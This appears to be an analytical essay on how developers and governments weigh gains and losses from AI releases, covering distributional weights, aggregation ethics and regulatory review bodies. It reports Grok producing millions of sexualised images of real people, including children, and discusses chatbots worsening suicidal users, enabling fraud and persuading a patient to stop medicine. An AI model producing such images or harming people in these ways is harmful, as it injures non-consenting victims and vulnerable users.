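On 29 December 2025, the social network X launched a feature that makes and edits images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to undress others in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and found 12,995 sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the scaled-up total at about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, or between 19,000 and 28,000 allowing for sampling error. The New York Times (2026) separately used two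 AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand.

The 3 million images do not represent 3 million victims, because some adults may have edited pictures of themselves and one person may appear in hundreds of images. The nonprofit did not look at the prompts or original photographs or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Consent is irrelevant for the images of children.

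Grok's usage log would record each of these images as a fulfilled request. If the people who requested them would have paid a dollar per image, a survey of users' willingness to pay would add $3 million to the benefits. The survey would not include a woman in one of the photographs unless she also used Grok. The economist John Harsanyi argued that gains from malice should not count, but a usage log doesn't record users' motives. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and five days later said it would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. During those five days, an account based on revenue would also have counted the feature's earnings as a benefit.

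Young people looking for work may be another group who lose out but don't appear in the log. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

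The 19% gap measures employment relative to the less-exposed group, not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them. If employment in the less-exposed group had risen by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed group. Much of the gap could also come from firms hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports that total American employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022. If the young workers in exposed jobs would otherwise have been 2% of the workforce, their entire shortfall would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, which 6% growth would easily hide.

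Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that it was not the most plausible cause of the gap, which an earlier version of the study had put at 16%. A rival explanation is the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to their pay records and found almost no average effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. But Fortune (2026) notes that the American gap remained after the researchers controlled for other economic shocks, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar findings on hiring in the United States and Britain. The gap has also kept widening, which makes a one-off shock in 2022 a less convincing explanation but doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

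If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, a survey of users could record the loss as a gain. Suppose a firm buys a $2,000 AI subscription instead of hiring a graduate for $40,000, and gets the same work done. It reports a saving of $38,000. If the graduate is out of work for the year, she loses $40,000 in pay, so she and the firm together are $2,000 worse off, the amount the AI company received. Leaving aside the value of her free time, society gains only once she finds other useful work. An economist studying the whole labour market could include her loss, but the firm and the developer would have no record of her.

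### Losses measured by what people can pay

A cost-benefit analysis can include a harm and still give it little weight because the victim is poor. Willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. Suppose an update makes a chatbot better at planning taxes but worse at explaining how to claim welfare benefits. A wealthy user might pay $200 for the improvement, while someone who can't afford heating might have only $30 to spend on avoiding the worse explanation. The update passes on those figures, even if it causes the poorer user far more hardship than it spares the richer one.

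The same method can make deaths abroad seem minor. American agencies use one value of a statistical life for rich and poor Americans alike, but economists often scale the value by income when they compare countries. American income per head is roughly 40 times Kenya's. If the value scales in proportion to income, a life valued at $13 million in the United States would be valued at about $325,000 in Kenya, and a chatbot failure that killed ten Kenyans would count for less than one that killed one American. Income weights are one way to correct this.

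The wording of the question also affects the total. Collis and Brynjolfsson measured users' gains by how much money people wanted to give up AI. To measure victims' losses the same way, an analyst would have to ask how much a woman would want before she let strangers publish a sexualised picture of her. Many women would refuse any amount. If the analyst instead asked what she would pay to prevent it, her answer could not exceed what she could afford.

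### Compensation that never arrives

A release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers. To compensate the people in the Grok images, somebody would first have to find them, and some may not know that the images exist. Job losses are even harder to compensate, because a 19% gap is a difference between groups and no one can say which applicants would have had a job without AI. A government that wanted to compensate the applicants who lost out would have to pay a whole age group or occupation, including many people who had lost nothing.

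American workers hurt by trade with China received little compensation. Economists generally expected the country to gain overall, and the winners could have shared their gains with workers whose factories closed. But David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, extra government payments made up only about a tenth of the lost income. In 2022 Congress let the main programme for workers displaced by trade close to new applicants. The families now suing OpenAI may be better compensated, but only if they can prove that ChatGPT caused their loss.

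### When the victims are easier to see than the benefits

One serious argument is that people already give concentrated harms too much weight, because visible victims can make officials and juries too cautious. Suppose a better model would have helped doctors find thousands of tumours three months earlier. Delaying its release could do more total harm to those patients than the visible victims suffer.

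The same may be true of mental health. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that AI can broaden access to support, but also that 0.07% of a huge user base is a lot of people. Suppose ChatGPT helped 2% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning and made things worse for 1%. It would have helped 24,000 people and harmed 12,000, but those it helped would have no reason to sue. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them less prepared for adult life, and reports that nearly nine in ten of those on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't measure how much they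 benefit, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

The evidence for a bias toward identifiable victims is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl as to an appeal based on statistics, but a larger replication in 2023 found no such difference. Victims also aren't always visible. NPR reported that a mother found nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT months after the daughter's death, and only because a friend asked to see her laptop.

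If ChatGPT helps 24,000 people and harms 12,000, that is an argument against withdrawing it, but not against repairing it. A version that helped the same people and harmed half as many would be better, but a favourable total gives the developer no reason to look for one.

Which mistake is more likely depends on who does the accounting. Juries may see too little of the benefits, but a developer has detailed records of its users and few of anyone else. A developer could partly correct for this by publishing, alongside the net gain, how many people it expects to suffer a severe loss and whether anyone will compensate them. In the worked example, if each fraud victim loses $10,000, repairing the model before deployment increases the net gain by only $10 million, but it also reduces the number of victims from 5,000 to 4,000.

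## Whether losses to worse-off people should count for more

After estimating how many people a release would hurt, analysts still have to decide how heavily to weigh those people's losses. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. Many economists would instead use distributional weights, which make a poorer person's dollar count for more. Others agree that poorer people need the money more but would leave the analysis unweighted and have governments help them through taxes and benefits.

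### Where the weight comes from

The usual argument for weights starts from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar adds less to people's wellbeing the more money they have. Economists often assume that an extra dollar adds 1/y<sup>η</sup> to the wellbeing of someone with income y. The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly money loses its value: when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η%. Dividing by the value of an extra dollar to someone with a chosen reference income, R, gives the weight:

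w = (R ÷ y)<sup>η</sup>

If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, so losing 1% of income is equally bad for everyone. If η is 2, a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the income.

Suppose a release makes a million people earning $100,000 better off by $10 each and 5,000 people earning $25,000 worse off by $1,000 each. The gains total $10 million and the losses $5 million, so the unweighted net gain is $5 million. The table uses a reference income of $50,000.

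| η | Weight at $100,000 | Weight at $25,000 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +$5.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −$5.0 million |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 2.64 | −$9.4 million |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.00 | −$17.5 million |

The sign changes at η = 0.5 because the losers have a quarter of the winners' income, so their dollars count 4<sup>η</sup> times as much. The winners' total gain is twice the losers' total loss, so the two balance when 4<sup>η</sup> is 2. The reference income, R, affects the size of the result but not its sign. With η at 1.4, the net loss is $3.6 million if R is $25,000 and $24.8 million if R is $100,000. However, R can change the sign if an analyst weights some entries but leaves others, such as the cost of a safeguard, in ordinary dollars.

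Most published estimates of η are well above 0.5. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites an estimate of 1.3, which Richard Layard and colleagues drew from surveys of life satisfaction, and one of 1.5, which Ben Groom and David Maddison reached by combining several methods. The release fails at either value, so in this case the decision to use weights matters much more than the exact figure.

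Weights can also change which precautions look worthwhile. In the first section's worked example, releasing the model now produced a net gain of $250 million, and repairing it first produced a net gain of $260 million. Suppose the fraud victims earn $25,000 and everyone else affected earns $100,000. If η is 1.4 and we measure gains and losses in dollars to someone earning $100,000, releasing now produces a net loss of about $48 million, while repairing first still produces a net gain of about $21 million. The advantage of repairing first grows from $10 million to about $70 million.

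### The case for leaving redistribution to taxes

The economist Arnold Harberger made the classic case against weights in *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1978). Layard's 1980 reply, which has the same title, sums up Harberger's two objections. One is that weights that differ too much between people can justify very wasteful projects. With η at 1.4, a dollar for someone earning $25,000 counts about seven times as much as a dollar for someone earning $100,000. A programme could then take $100 from the richer person, lose $85 in administration, give $15 to the poorer one and still pass the cost-benefit test.

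Harberger also objects that weights can imply regressive marginal tax rates, under which people pay a lower rate on each extra dollar as they earn more. The public considers such rates unfair, even though the weights are meant to make policy fairer.

The wasteful programme passes only because the analyst compared it with doing nothing. If a cash benefit could deliver $70 of every $100, comparing the two would show that the cash benefit is far better. But the same reasoning can count against using weights to block a release, because a transfer of money might do better there too.

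Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed that argument in 1994. In the example, blocking the release protects the 5,000 losers but gives up a net gain of $5 million. Suppose the government instead allowed the release, taxed each of the million winners $6 and paid each loser $1,200. Everyone would then be better off than under a ban, the winners by $4 each and the losers by $200 each.

The tax may discourage work, but so does a legal rule that favours the poor. If people expect rules to cost them more as they earn more, they have less reason to earn more. The rule also sacrifices the $5 million. Kaplow and Shavell therefore concluded that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that the tax system should redistribute.

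### Why the tax may never come

An income tax depends on how much people earn, not on whether a chatbot helped somebody defraud them. To pay $1,200 to each victim, the government would have to find all 5,000. If it could only raise benefits for everyone earning about $25,000, and there were 20 million such people, the $6 million would come to 30 cents each, leaving each victim $999.70 worse off. Kaplow and Shavell's argument works well when a policy hurts a whole income group, but badly when harms are concentrated, because these may ruin one person and leave a neighbour with the same income untouched.

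Governments also often fail to make the transfer when they could, as they did with the American workers hurt by Chinese imports. Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, argues that we should expect this because voters judge policies one at a time and many dislike redistribution through taxes. He also argues that efficient rules tend to favour the rich, who can pay more for what they want. If he is right, poorer people can't count on gains from some decisions to make up for losses from others, because the same bias affects every decision.

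Weights may be justified even where the tax system does some redistribution. Olof Johansson-Stenman's *Distributional Weights in Cost Benefit Analysis* (2005) identifies many cases in which weights are "second-best" optimal, meaning the best choice when an ideal policy isn't available. In one such case, the projects being compared affect tax revenue equally for each dollar spent. Most of the results hold whether or not the income tax is well designed.

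The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* that losses to worse-off people should count for more. He would build concern for equity into the analysis by giving those losses more weight, so that a decision-maker doesn't see a favourable total first and a paragraph about fairness later.

Kaplow and Shavell are right that paying the losers is better than blocking a release with a net gain, since giving their losses more weight doesn't compensate them. But whether to weight the losses depends on whether the payment will happen, and the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require it. If the developer had set aside $5 million and had a workable way to find the victims, an analyst could count their losses as compensated and leave them unweighted. Without such an arrangement, assuming that taxes will compensate the victims makes the release look better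 than it is.

### Weights in American and British policy

The US government briefly adopted income weights. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory impact analysis, agencies were supposed to describe who gains and loses separately from the main total. A draft revision in April 2023 included the option of weighting costs and benefits by income.

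Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank that studies inequality, supported the option. It also objected to how agencies treated transfers, which move money from one group to another. When the Trump administration proposed restricting eligibility for food assistance in 2019, its analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from recipients to the government. In an unweighted total, a $1 billion transfer cancels out, because one side loses what the other gains. If the recipients earn $25,000 and the taxpayers $50,000, weighting with η at 1.4 turns the transfer into a net loss of $1.64 billion.

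The economist Kip Viscusi, one of the draft's official peer reviewers, advised the budget office to drop the weights. Other critics wanted agencies to publish more about who gains and loses but not to build value judgements into the totals. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final circular of November 2023 kept the draft's recommendations on weighting and used 1.4 for η. The administration also revised Circular A-94, which covers government spending and is the subject of Liscow and Sunstein's *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

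On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the head of the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025). The office rescinded the 2023 version in February (Dudley, 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*), so the weights lasted 15 months.

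Britain still uses them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guidance on appraising its own proposals, gives this formula in its February text:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)<sup>1.3</sup>

Officials first adjust both incomes for the size and make-up of households, since a family of four needs more money than a single person to live equally well. They must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. If a proposal's effects on different groups are small, officials can describe them without calculating weights. If redistribution is an objective or the effects are highly significant, they should estimate how the proposal changes each group's welfare.

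The Treasury has not always used the same figure for how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) pointed out that the Treasury used 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people today but 1 when comparing people today with richer people in the future. They judged anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommended 1.25 for both purposes. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). When HM Treasury updated the Green Book in October, it described the changes as being about discounting.

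The Green Book covers public spending and regulation, so it doesn't apply when a company releases a model, but a developer could easily copy its formula. Finding out the victims' incomes would be hard, especially if they had never used the model. A group's median income can also give a misleading weight. If half of the 5,000 losers earned $10,000 and the other half $40,000, the median would still be $25,000. But with η at 1.4, their average weight would be 5.4, about twice the 2.6 in the table, because the poorest people's losses count for much more.

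### Harms that income doesn't measure

Suppose a chatbot persuades a surgeon earning $400,000 to stop taking a medicine, and she has a stroke that leaves her paralysed. With a reference income of $50,000 and η at 1.4, her losses get a weight of about one eighteenth. If the analyst values the injury at $5 million, it counts as $272,000 in the total, as much as a $103,000 loss to someone earning $25,000.

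That result is absurd because the argument for the weight was about money. A rich person probably misses a dollar less than a poor person does, but there is no reason to think she minds paralysis less. Her income before the stroke is also a poor guide to how badly off she will be after it.

Weighting causes a similar problem when the losses are deaths. With American income as the reference and η at 1, losses in Kenya would get a weight of 40, which would raise the previous section's value for a Kenyan life from $325,000 to $13 million, the same as for an American life. With η at 1.4, the Kenyan value would be about $57 million. One Kenyan death would then count for more than four American deaths, which few people who object to the $325,000 figure would want.

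Valuing every death equally, without income weights, avoids both results. Adler objects that average values have no theoretical basis and can force people to spend more on safety than they would like. If each death is valued at $13 million, a safeguard that reduces each user's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is valued at $1,300 per user. A poor user might prefer to keep the $1,300. This objection is good when the people protected also pay, but weaker when the developer or its users pay to protect somebody else.

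Income weights also don't account for the size of each person's loss. The formula gives the same weighted loss whether 5,000 people lose $1,000 each or 500 people with the same income lose $10,000 each. But someone who earns $25,000 and loses $10,000 gives up luxuries first and then necessities, so losing the last dollars hurts more than losing the first. An analyst can account for this by calculating each person's wellbeing before and after the loss, instead of multiplying the loss by a fixed weight. With η at 1.4, this raises the weighted loss for the 500 people from $13.2 million to $18.7 million.

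### Limits on adding up small gains

Small gains can outweigh even a severe loss if enough people receive them. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users earned $100,000 a year, and 5,000 people earning $25,000 a year lost $1,000 each, a gain of four cents per user would outweigh those losses with η at 1.4. Without weights, a little over half a cent per user would be enough. The weights raise the number of small gains needed, but a product with so many users can still reach it easily.

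Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, give more weight to a poor person's dollar because it does more good. Some philosophers go further and hold that the same amount of good matters more when it goes to someone worse off, which Derek Parfit called the priority view. An analyst can represent this view by using a higher η than the evidence on wellbeing alone would support. If one person has a quarter of another's income, a dollar counts about 7 times as much for the poorer person when η is 1.4, 64 times when it is 3, and about a million times when it is 10. As η rises without limit, only the worst-off person matters, and the smallest loss to that person would outweigh any gain to everyone else.

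The priority view can measure how badly off people are by something other than income, so it could give the paralysed surgeon's loss a great deal of weight, much as some health agencies give extra weight to treatments for severe illness. But unless the priority is absolute, enough small gains to other people will still outweigh her injury.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon rejected adding up small benefits to many people to outweigh a serious harm to one. He imagined a worker, Jones, trapped by fallen equipment in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects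 on their own behalf, so Jones's pain has to be compared with one viewer's disappointment, not with the combined disappointment of millions.

Comparing people only one at a time would make it hard to explain why saving five lives is better than saving one. As a compromise, Alex Voorhoeve proposed in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that claims can add up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is serious enough if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A person might be allowed to save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, so saving enough arms can outweigh saving a life, but no number of headaches can, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

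Most people would probably think it wrong to take $10 if it meant that a stranger with an income of $25,000 would lose $1,000. If so, on Voorhoeve's view the $10 gains in the example don't count against the losses, and the release fails however many people receive them, even with η at 0.

Applied strictly, such a rule would forbid many ordinary activities, such as driving delivery vans, which bring people small conveniences and occasionally kill someone. One reply is to judge each person's prospects before anybody knows who will be harmed. If the 5,000 losers were a random selection of the million users, each user would be accepting a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1,000 in return for $10. The expected loss is $5, so many people would reasonably accept. A person who doesn't use the model gets the risk without the $10 and has no reason to agree. Limits on adding up gains are therefore more persuasive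 for the women in the Grok images than for most risks that users choose to take.

Voorhoeve's view can also produce a circular ranking. Enough broken fingers might outweigh several lost arms, and enough lost arms might outweigh a death, yet no number of broken fingers could outweigh the death. The choice between two releases could then depend on whether a third was available, which makes the view awkward for ranking options but easier to use as a limit. A regulator might require a developer to prevent or compensate losses above a certain size before counting small gains to other people, but someone would have to choose that size.

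### Who may choose the weights

Any total of gains and losses assumes some value of η, and an unweighted total sets it to 0. Supporters of unweighted totals would say that a dollar can still matter more to a poor person than to a rich one, but that the tax system should deal with the difference. That is a reasonable view about which institution should help the poor, but someone still has to decide to rely on that view, including when no tax change is likely.

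A developer is badly placed to make this choice for the public. When its customers are richer than the people its model harms, a low η makes the release look better, and the developer could pick a different value for each release. It would be more credible if it adopted a value set by someone else, such as the Green Book's, before it knew the results. A company is free to hold itself to a stricter standard than the public requires, but using a looser one to justify losses to people who had no say is a problem.

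Economists can narrow the choice. Freeman and Groom examined estimates, surveyed interested parties and consulted academics, and noticed that the Treasury was using two values for much the same thing. But research can't settle whether a society should give the worst off more priority than the evidence on wellbeing implies. The OECD, in *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis*, concedes that there is "no easy answer" to what the weights should be. Brent (1984), in *Use of Distributional Weights in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, surveyed the rival methods, which range from setting weights "a priori" to "revealed preference", where analysts infer them from choices governments have already made. Inferring η from an existing tax schedule assumes that whoever wrote the schedule got the balance right.

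An elected body, or ministers who answer to one, have the strongest claim to make this choice, because the people who will live with the result disagree about fairness. Britain's review is a fair model, since experts made recommendations and ministers accepted most of them. In the United States, one president's budget office introduced the weights and the next president had them withdrawn, without Congress voting on either change. If a licensing authority worked under guidance that changes this easily, the same model could fail one year and pass the next. Congress could put a range for η in the law, which would be harder to reverse. People abroad would still have no say, and the Green Book's formula compares incomes only with the British median.

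Courts don't give extra weight to the losses of worse-off people, though they usually don't state this choice. Damages for an injury normally include lost earnings, so a developer would owe far more to a surgeon it left unable to work than to a cleaner. A developer that thought only about liability would therefore take more care to protect high earners. But damages go to the victim, and once a cleaner has been fully compensated for a financial loss, that loss no longer needs extra weight.

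Publishing results under several weights would help with much of this. The Green Book tells officials to calculate break-even figures, which it calls switching values. In the original example, the developer could report that the release passes only if η is below 0.5. Anyone who accepts Freeman and Groom's range of 1 to 1.5 would then know that the release fails, without choosing a value within it.

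Sometimes the switching value falls inside the range. If each of the million winners gained $26 instead of $10, the switching value would be about 1.2. The release would have a net gain of $3 million with η at 1, the value the Treasury used for discounting, and a net loss of about $1.8 million with η at 1.3, the value it used for comparing rich and poor. Publishing both results would show readers what the disagreement was about, but someone would still have to decide whether to release the model. Similarly, Freeman and Groom recommended against testing several discount rates because, they argued, the government should have a single best view of what counts as social welfare.

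A developer can also slant its report by choosing which results to publish. If it showed the original example only with η at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, it would report a net gain every time. To prevent this, the public body that set the range would also have to say which value to use in deciding a close case.

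## What happened when governments had their impact analyses reviewed

A government department that wants a new rule is in much the same position as a developer that wants to release a model, since each writes the estimate used to judge its own plan. Several governments have reviewers who check departments' estimates, and their record shows what a reviewer can and can't achieve.

### Three review bodies

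The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews American agencies' analyses. Britain set up its Regulatory Policy Committee in 2009, and the European Commission created its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015 to replace an earlier board. The table gives the British rules as they stood after a 2023 reform.

| | OIRA | Regulatory Policy Committee | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
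|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The president chooses its head, and the Senate confirms the choice | The business secretary | The European Commission |
| What it sees | The draft rule and its analysis | The department's impact assessment | The draft impact assessment |
| What it can block | It can return a rule to the agency, subject to the president | Nothing | It can demand a new draft, but the Commission can proceed after two negative opinions |
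| What it publishes | The dates of each review, and letters returning rules | Its opinions | Its opinions, once the Commission has made its proposal |

OIRA has the most power of the three but the least independence, because its head works for the president whose agencies it reviews. Its reach grew in February 2025, when President Trump ordered bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had been exempt, to submit their significant rules too. That October, OIRA said it would normally finish reviewing deregulatory rules within 28 days. The average review of any rule in 2006 took 56 days, according to Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*

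The British committee rejected more than 40% of the assessments it saw in 2010 and about 20% in 2012. Departments may have improved their analysis, or they may have learned what the committee wanted to see. Ministers can also ignore the committee. In November 2024 it rated the assessment of the Employment Rights Bill "not fit for purpose", but the government had already introduced the bill, which became law in December 2025. Ministers did drop one of the bill's main promises, protection against unfair dismissal from the first day in a job, but under pressure from employers and the House of Lords.

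In 2016 and 2017 the EU board's first opinion was negative for just over 40% of impact assessments. Most of those passed on the second attempt. In 2021 the board twice rejected the assessment for a law making large companies answer for abuses in their supply chains, but the Commission proposed the law anyway the following February. In 2025 the Commission proposed weakening the same law without an impact assessment, so the board had nothing to review. The European Ombudsman later found that the Commission's handling of this and other urgent proposals amounted to maladministration.

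The board also rejected the first impact assessment for the EU AI Act in December 2020, then accepted a revised one in March 2021. But the proposed Act had no obligations for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during negotiations, and the board doesn't review amendments, so it never checked an analysis of the rules that now apply to frontier models.

### Whether review improves analysis or decisions

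Hahn and Tetlock found little evidence that all this work had improved American regulation. They concluded that the quality of government analyses "falls far short of basic standards of economic research". In a sample of 74 analyses of environmental rules, 69% gave no figures for net benefits. Another test counted how many of 76 items that a good analysis might include were in each one. Analyses written up to 1990 averaged 30.0 items and later ones 30.5, so years of review had made almost no difference to the score.

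Only 19% of the 70 impact analyses that the European Commission had completed by June 2005 gave a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65% in the American sample. The Commission had no review board at the time, so the gap is consistent with review improving analyses somewhat. But different people scored the two samples, using different standards.

A later American scorecard, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, graded the analyses of that year's most economically significant proposed rules from 0 to 5 on a list of criteria. It found that their average quality was somewhat better than earlier scorecards had suggested, though still not high, and that it varied widely. Only a minority of the rules showed signs that the agency had used its analysis to make a significant decision.

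It is harder to tell whether review changes decisions. OIRA reviewed 600 rules in 2006 and accepted 69% of them with changes, but the changes didn't necessarily improve the rules. One statistical study cited by Hahn and Tetlock covered 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. Effective review should have rejected the rules that cost the most per life saved, but the rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones that went ahead. Of 95 major rules issued between 1995 and 2005 with substantial costs and benefits expressed in dollars, 14 probably cost more than they were worth on the agencies' own figures.

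The favourable evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap a rule that limited lead in petrol. It tightened the rule instead, after an analysis put the benefits of a stricter limit at more than $20 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults, and the costs at less than $2 billion. Another researcher asked economists about twelve environmental rules they had worked on. The economists reported that analysis had reduced the costs of all twelve and increased the benefits of five. Although they were judging their own work, they were also the people most familiar with it.

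Review may also deter officials from proposing bad rules, though no study can count the rules they never propose. Hahn and Tetlock estimated that an agency spent about $700,000 analysing a major rule, and OIRA about $20,000 reviewing it. For 100 rules a year, that comes to $72 million, so improving a single rule by that amount would pay for the whole system. They thought many rules gained far more, but admitted that they couldn't prove it.

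The low cost of these reviews is also a reason to expect little from them. A reviewer who spends a thirty-fifth of what the analyst spent can spot a missing alternative or an implausible assumption, but can't rebuild the analysis.

### The locks on the Upper Mississippi

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds most of the country's federal locks, dams and flood defences. It also does the cost-benefit analysis used to decide whether a project is worth proposing to Congress, and many of its employees are paid from the funding for those projects.

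In the 1990s the Corps studied whether to lengthen seven locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. The existing locks are mostly 600 feet long, while a standard tow of 15 barges is about 1,050 feet, so crews have to take each tow through in two parts. Longer locks would save time, but whether they would save enough to justify spending about $1 billion depended on how much cargo would use the river in future and on what shippers would do if it became more crowded.

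Suppose congestion would add $2 a ton to the cost of moving 100 million tons a year by barge. If the shippers had no alternative, longer locks would save them $200 million. But if half the cargo could go by rail for only 50 cents a ton more than barges cost now, longer locks would save those shippers no more than 50 cents a ton, and the total savings would fall to $125 million. The Corps's economic model represented this choice with a parameter called the N-value. A lower N-value meant fewer shippers would leave the river as barge costs rose, which made the locks look more valuable.

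Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, managed the technical side of the economic study for five years. His team preliminarily found that the costs would far outweigh the benefits. In February 2000 he told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2000), which handles federal whistleblower disclosures, that officials had manipulated the key variables to reverse that result. The office asked the defence secretary to investigate within 60 days. The Pentagon asked for four extensions, and the findings came out in December.

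The findings largely supported Sweeney. The Army's inspector general found that the colonel in charge of the district had ordered his staff to use an N-value of 1.2 because he knew it would favour large-scale construction. According to a summary by the Army Board for Correction of Military Records (2010), he did so against the advice of the study's economists, and the number rested on flawed mathematics and had no valid empirical basis. Two generals had created the climate that led to the manipulation. According to CBS News, the inspector general also found that shipping and farming companies that wanted the locks had been given improper access to the $54 million study.

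Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reports that the inspector general found "strong indications" that a bias towards large construction projects might extend throughout the Army Corps of Engineers. *Army Corps of Engineers* (Carter, 2001), a report for Congress, describes one likely source of the bias, an internal plan to increase the civil works budget by 20% in about five years. However, the inspector general did not find blatant fraud. The Corps's supporters, including ports, barge companies and some farmers, said critics were judging a large agency by a few complicated cases.

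The colonel had already retired, and his punishment was mild. The Army sent him a letter of admonishment and kept it out of his personnel file. It chose not to reprimand him because the vice chief of staff believed the colonel had used his own method and had thought it more reasonable. That may be true, and if so, the case is more relevant to AI companies, because an official can overrule his experts on the one number that decides the result without believing he is cheating.

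A panel of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, then reviewed the economics. It found that the general approach to estimating benefits was sound, but that the assumptions, the data and the way the models were used were flawed. Government Executive's *Army Corps chief defends employees accused of data-rigging* (2001) reports that the Corps's new chief defended his employees but promised changes. The Corps reworked the study, but in 2006 the Army's top civilian official for public works still called the cost-benefit case "uncertain" and "inconsistent", according to MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006). Some independent economists expected the project to return as little as five cents on the dollar.

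Congress authorised the seven locks the next year. In 2021 it provided $732 million for the first of them, at Lock and Dam 25 in Missouri, according to Marine Link. The Corps awarded a contract for the foundations in July 2026, as The Waterways Journal's *J.F. Brennan Gets $43.6 Million Contract For Lock 25 Expansion Project* (2026) reports. The Corps is building the lock even though a whistleblower, a military investigation and a panel of national experts all found serious faults in the analysis the project depended on. Legislators are entitled to want the lock for other reasons, such as jobs or a reserve lock for emergencies.

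### Peer review that arrived too late

The 2007 law that authorised the locks also required outside experts to review the Corps's larger and more controversial studies. By January 2012 they had reviewed 49, at a cost of about $9 million, according to *Peer Review Process for Civil Works Project Studies Can Be Improved* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

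In its published final responses to 17 of the reviews, the Corps adopted 231 of 274 recommendations, partly adopted 31 and rejected 12. Yet Corps officials told GAO that they knew of no study whose outcome had changed as a result of the reviews.

A high adoption rate is poor evidence that the reviews had influence, because most of the recommendations were easy to accept and headquarters had told staff to adopt them whenever possible. Of the 910 recommendations in all the completed reviews, 672 asked the Corps to add or clarify something, or said that it had not dealt with an issue sufficiently. Only 77 identified a problem with the economic, engineering or environmental analysis itself. Some staff felt pressure to accept even recommendations that were burdensome and made no difference to the result.

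The bigger problem was that the experts usually received a study after the Corps had chosen its preferred design and released a draft to the public. When one panel thought that a rejected design for flood defences in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, might work better than the chosen one, the Corps replied that its comparison had been sound and kept its choice. But on a flood project in California, the Corps brought in the panel before picking a design. That panel suggested three changes to the analyses and models, and the Corps had time to make them before it compared the options. Officials said they usually held reviews late to avoid delaying their studies. They also thought their internal reviews were catching the same problems, which would be another reason for the lack of changes.

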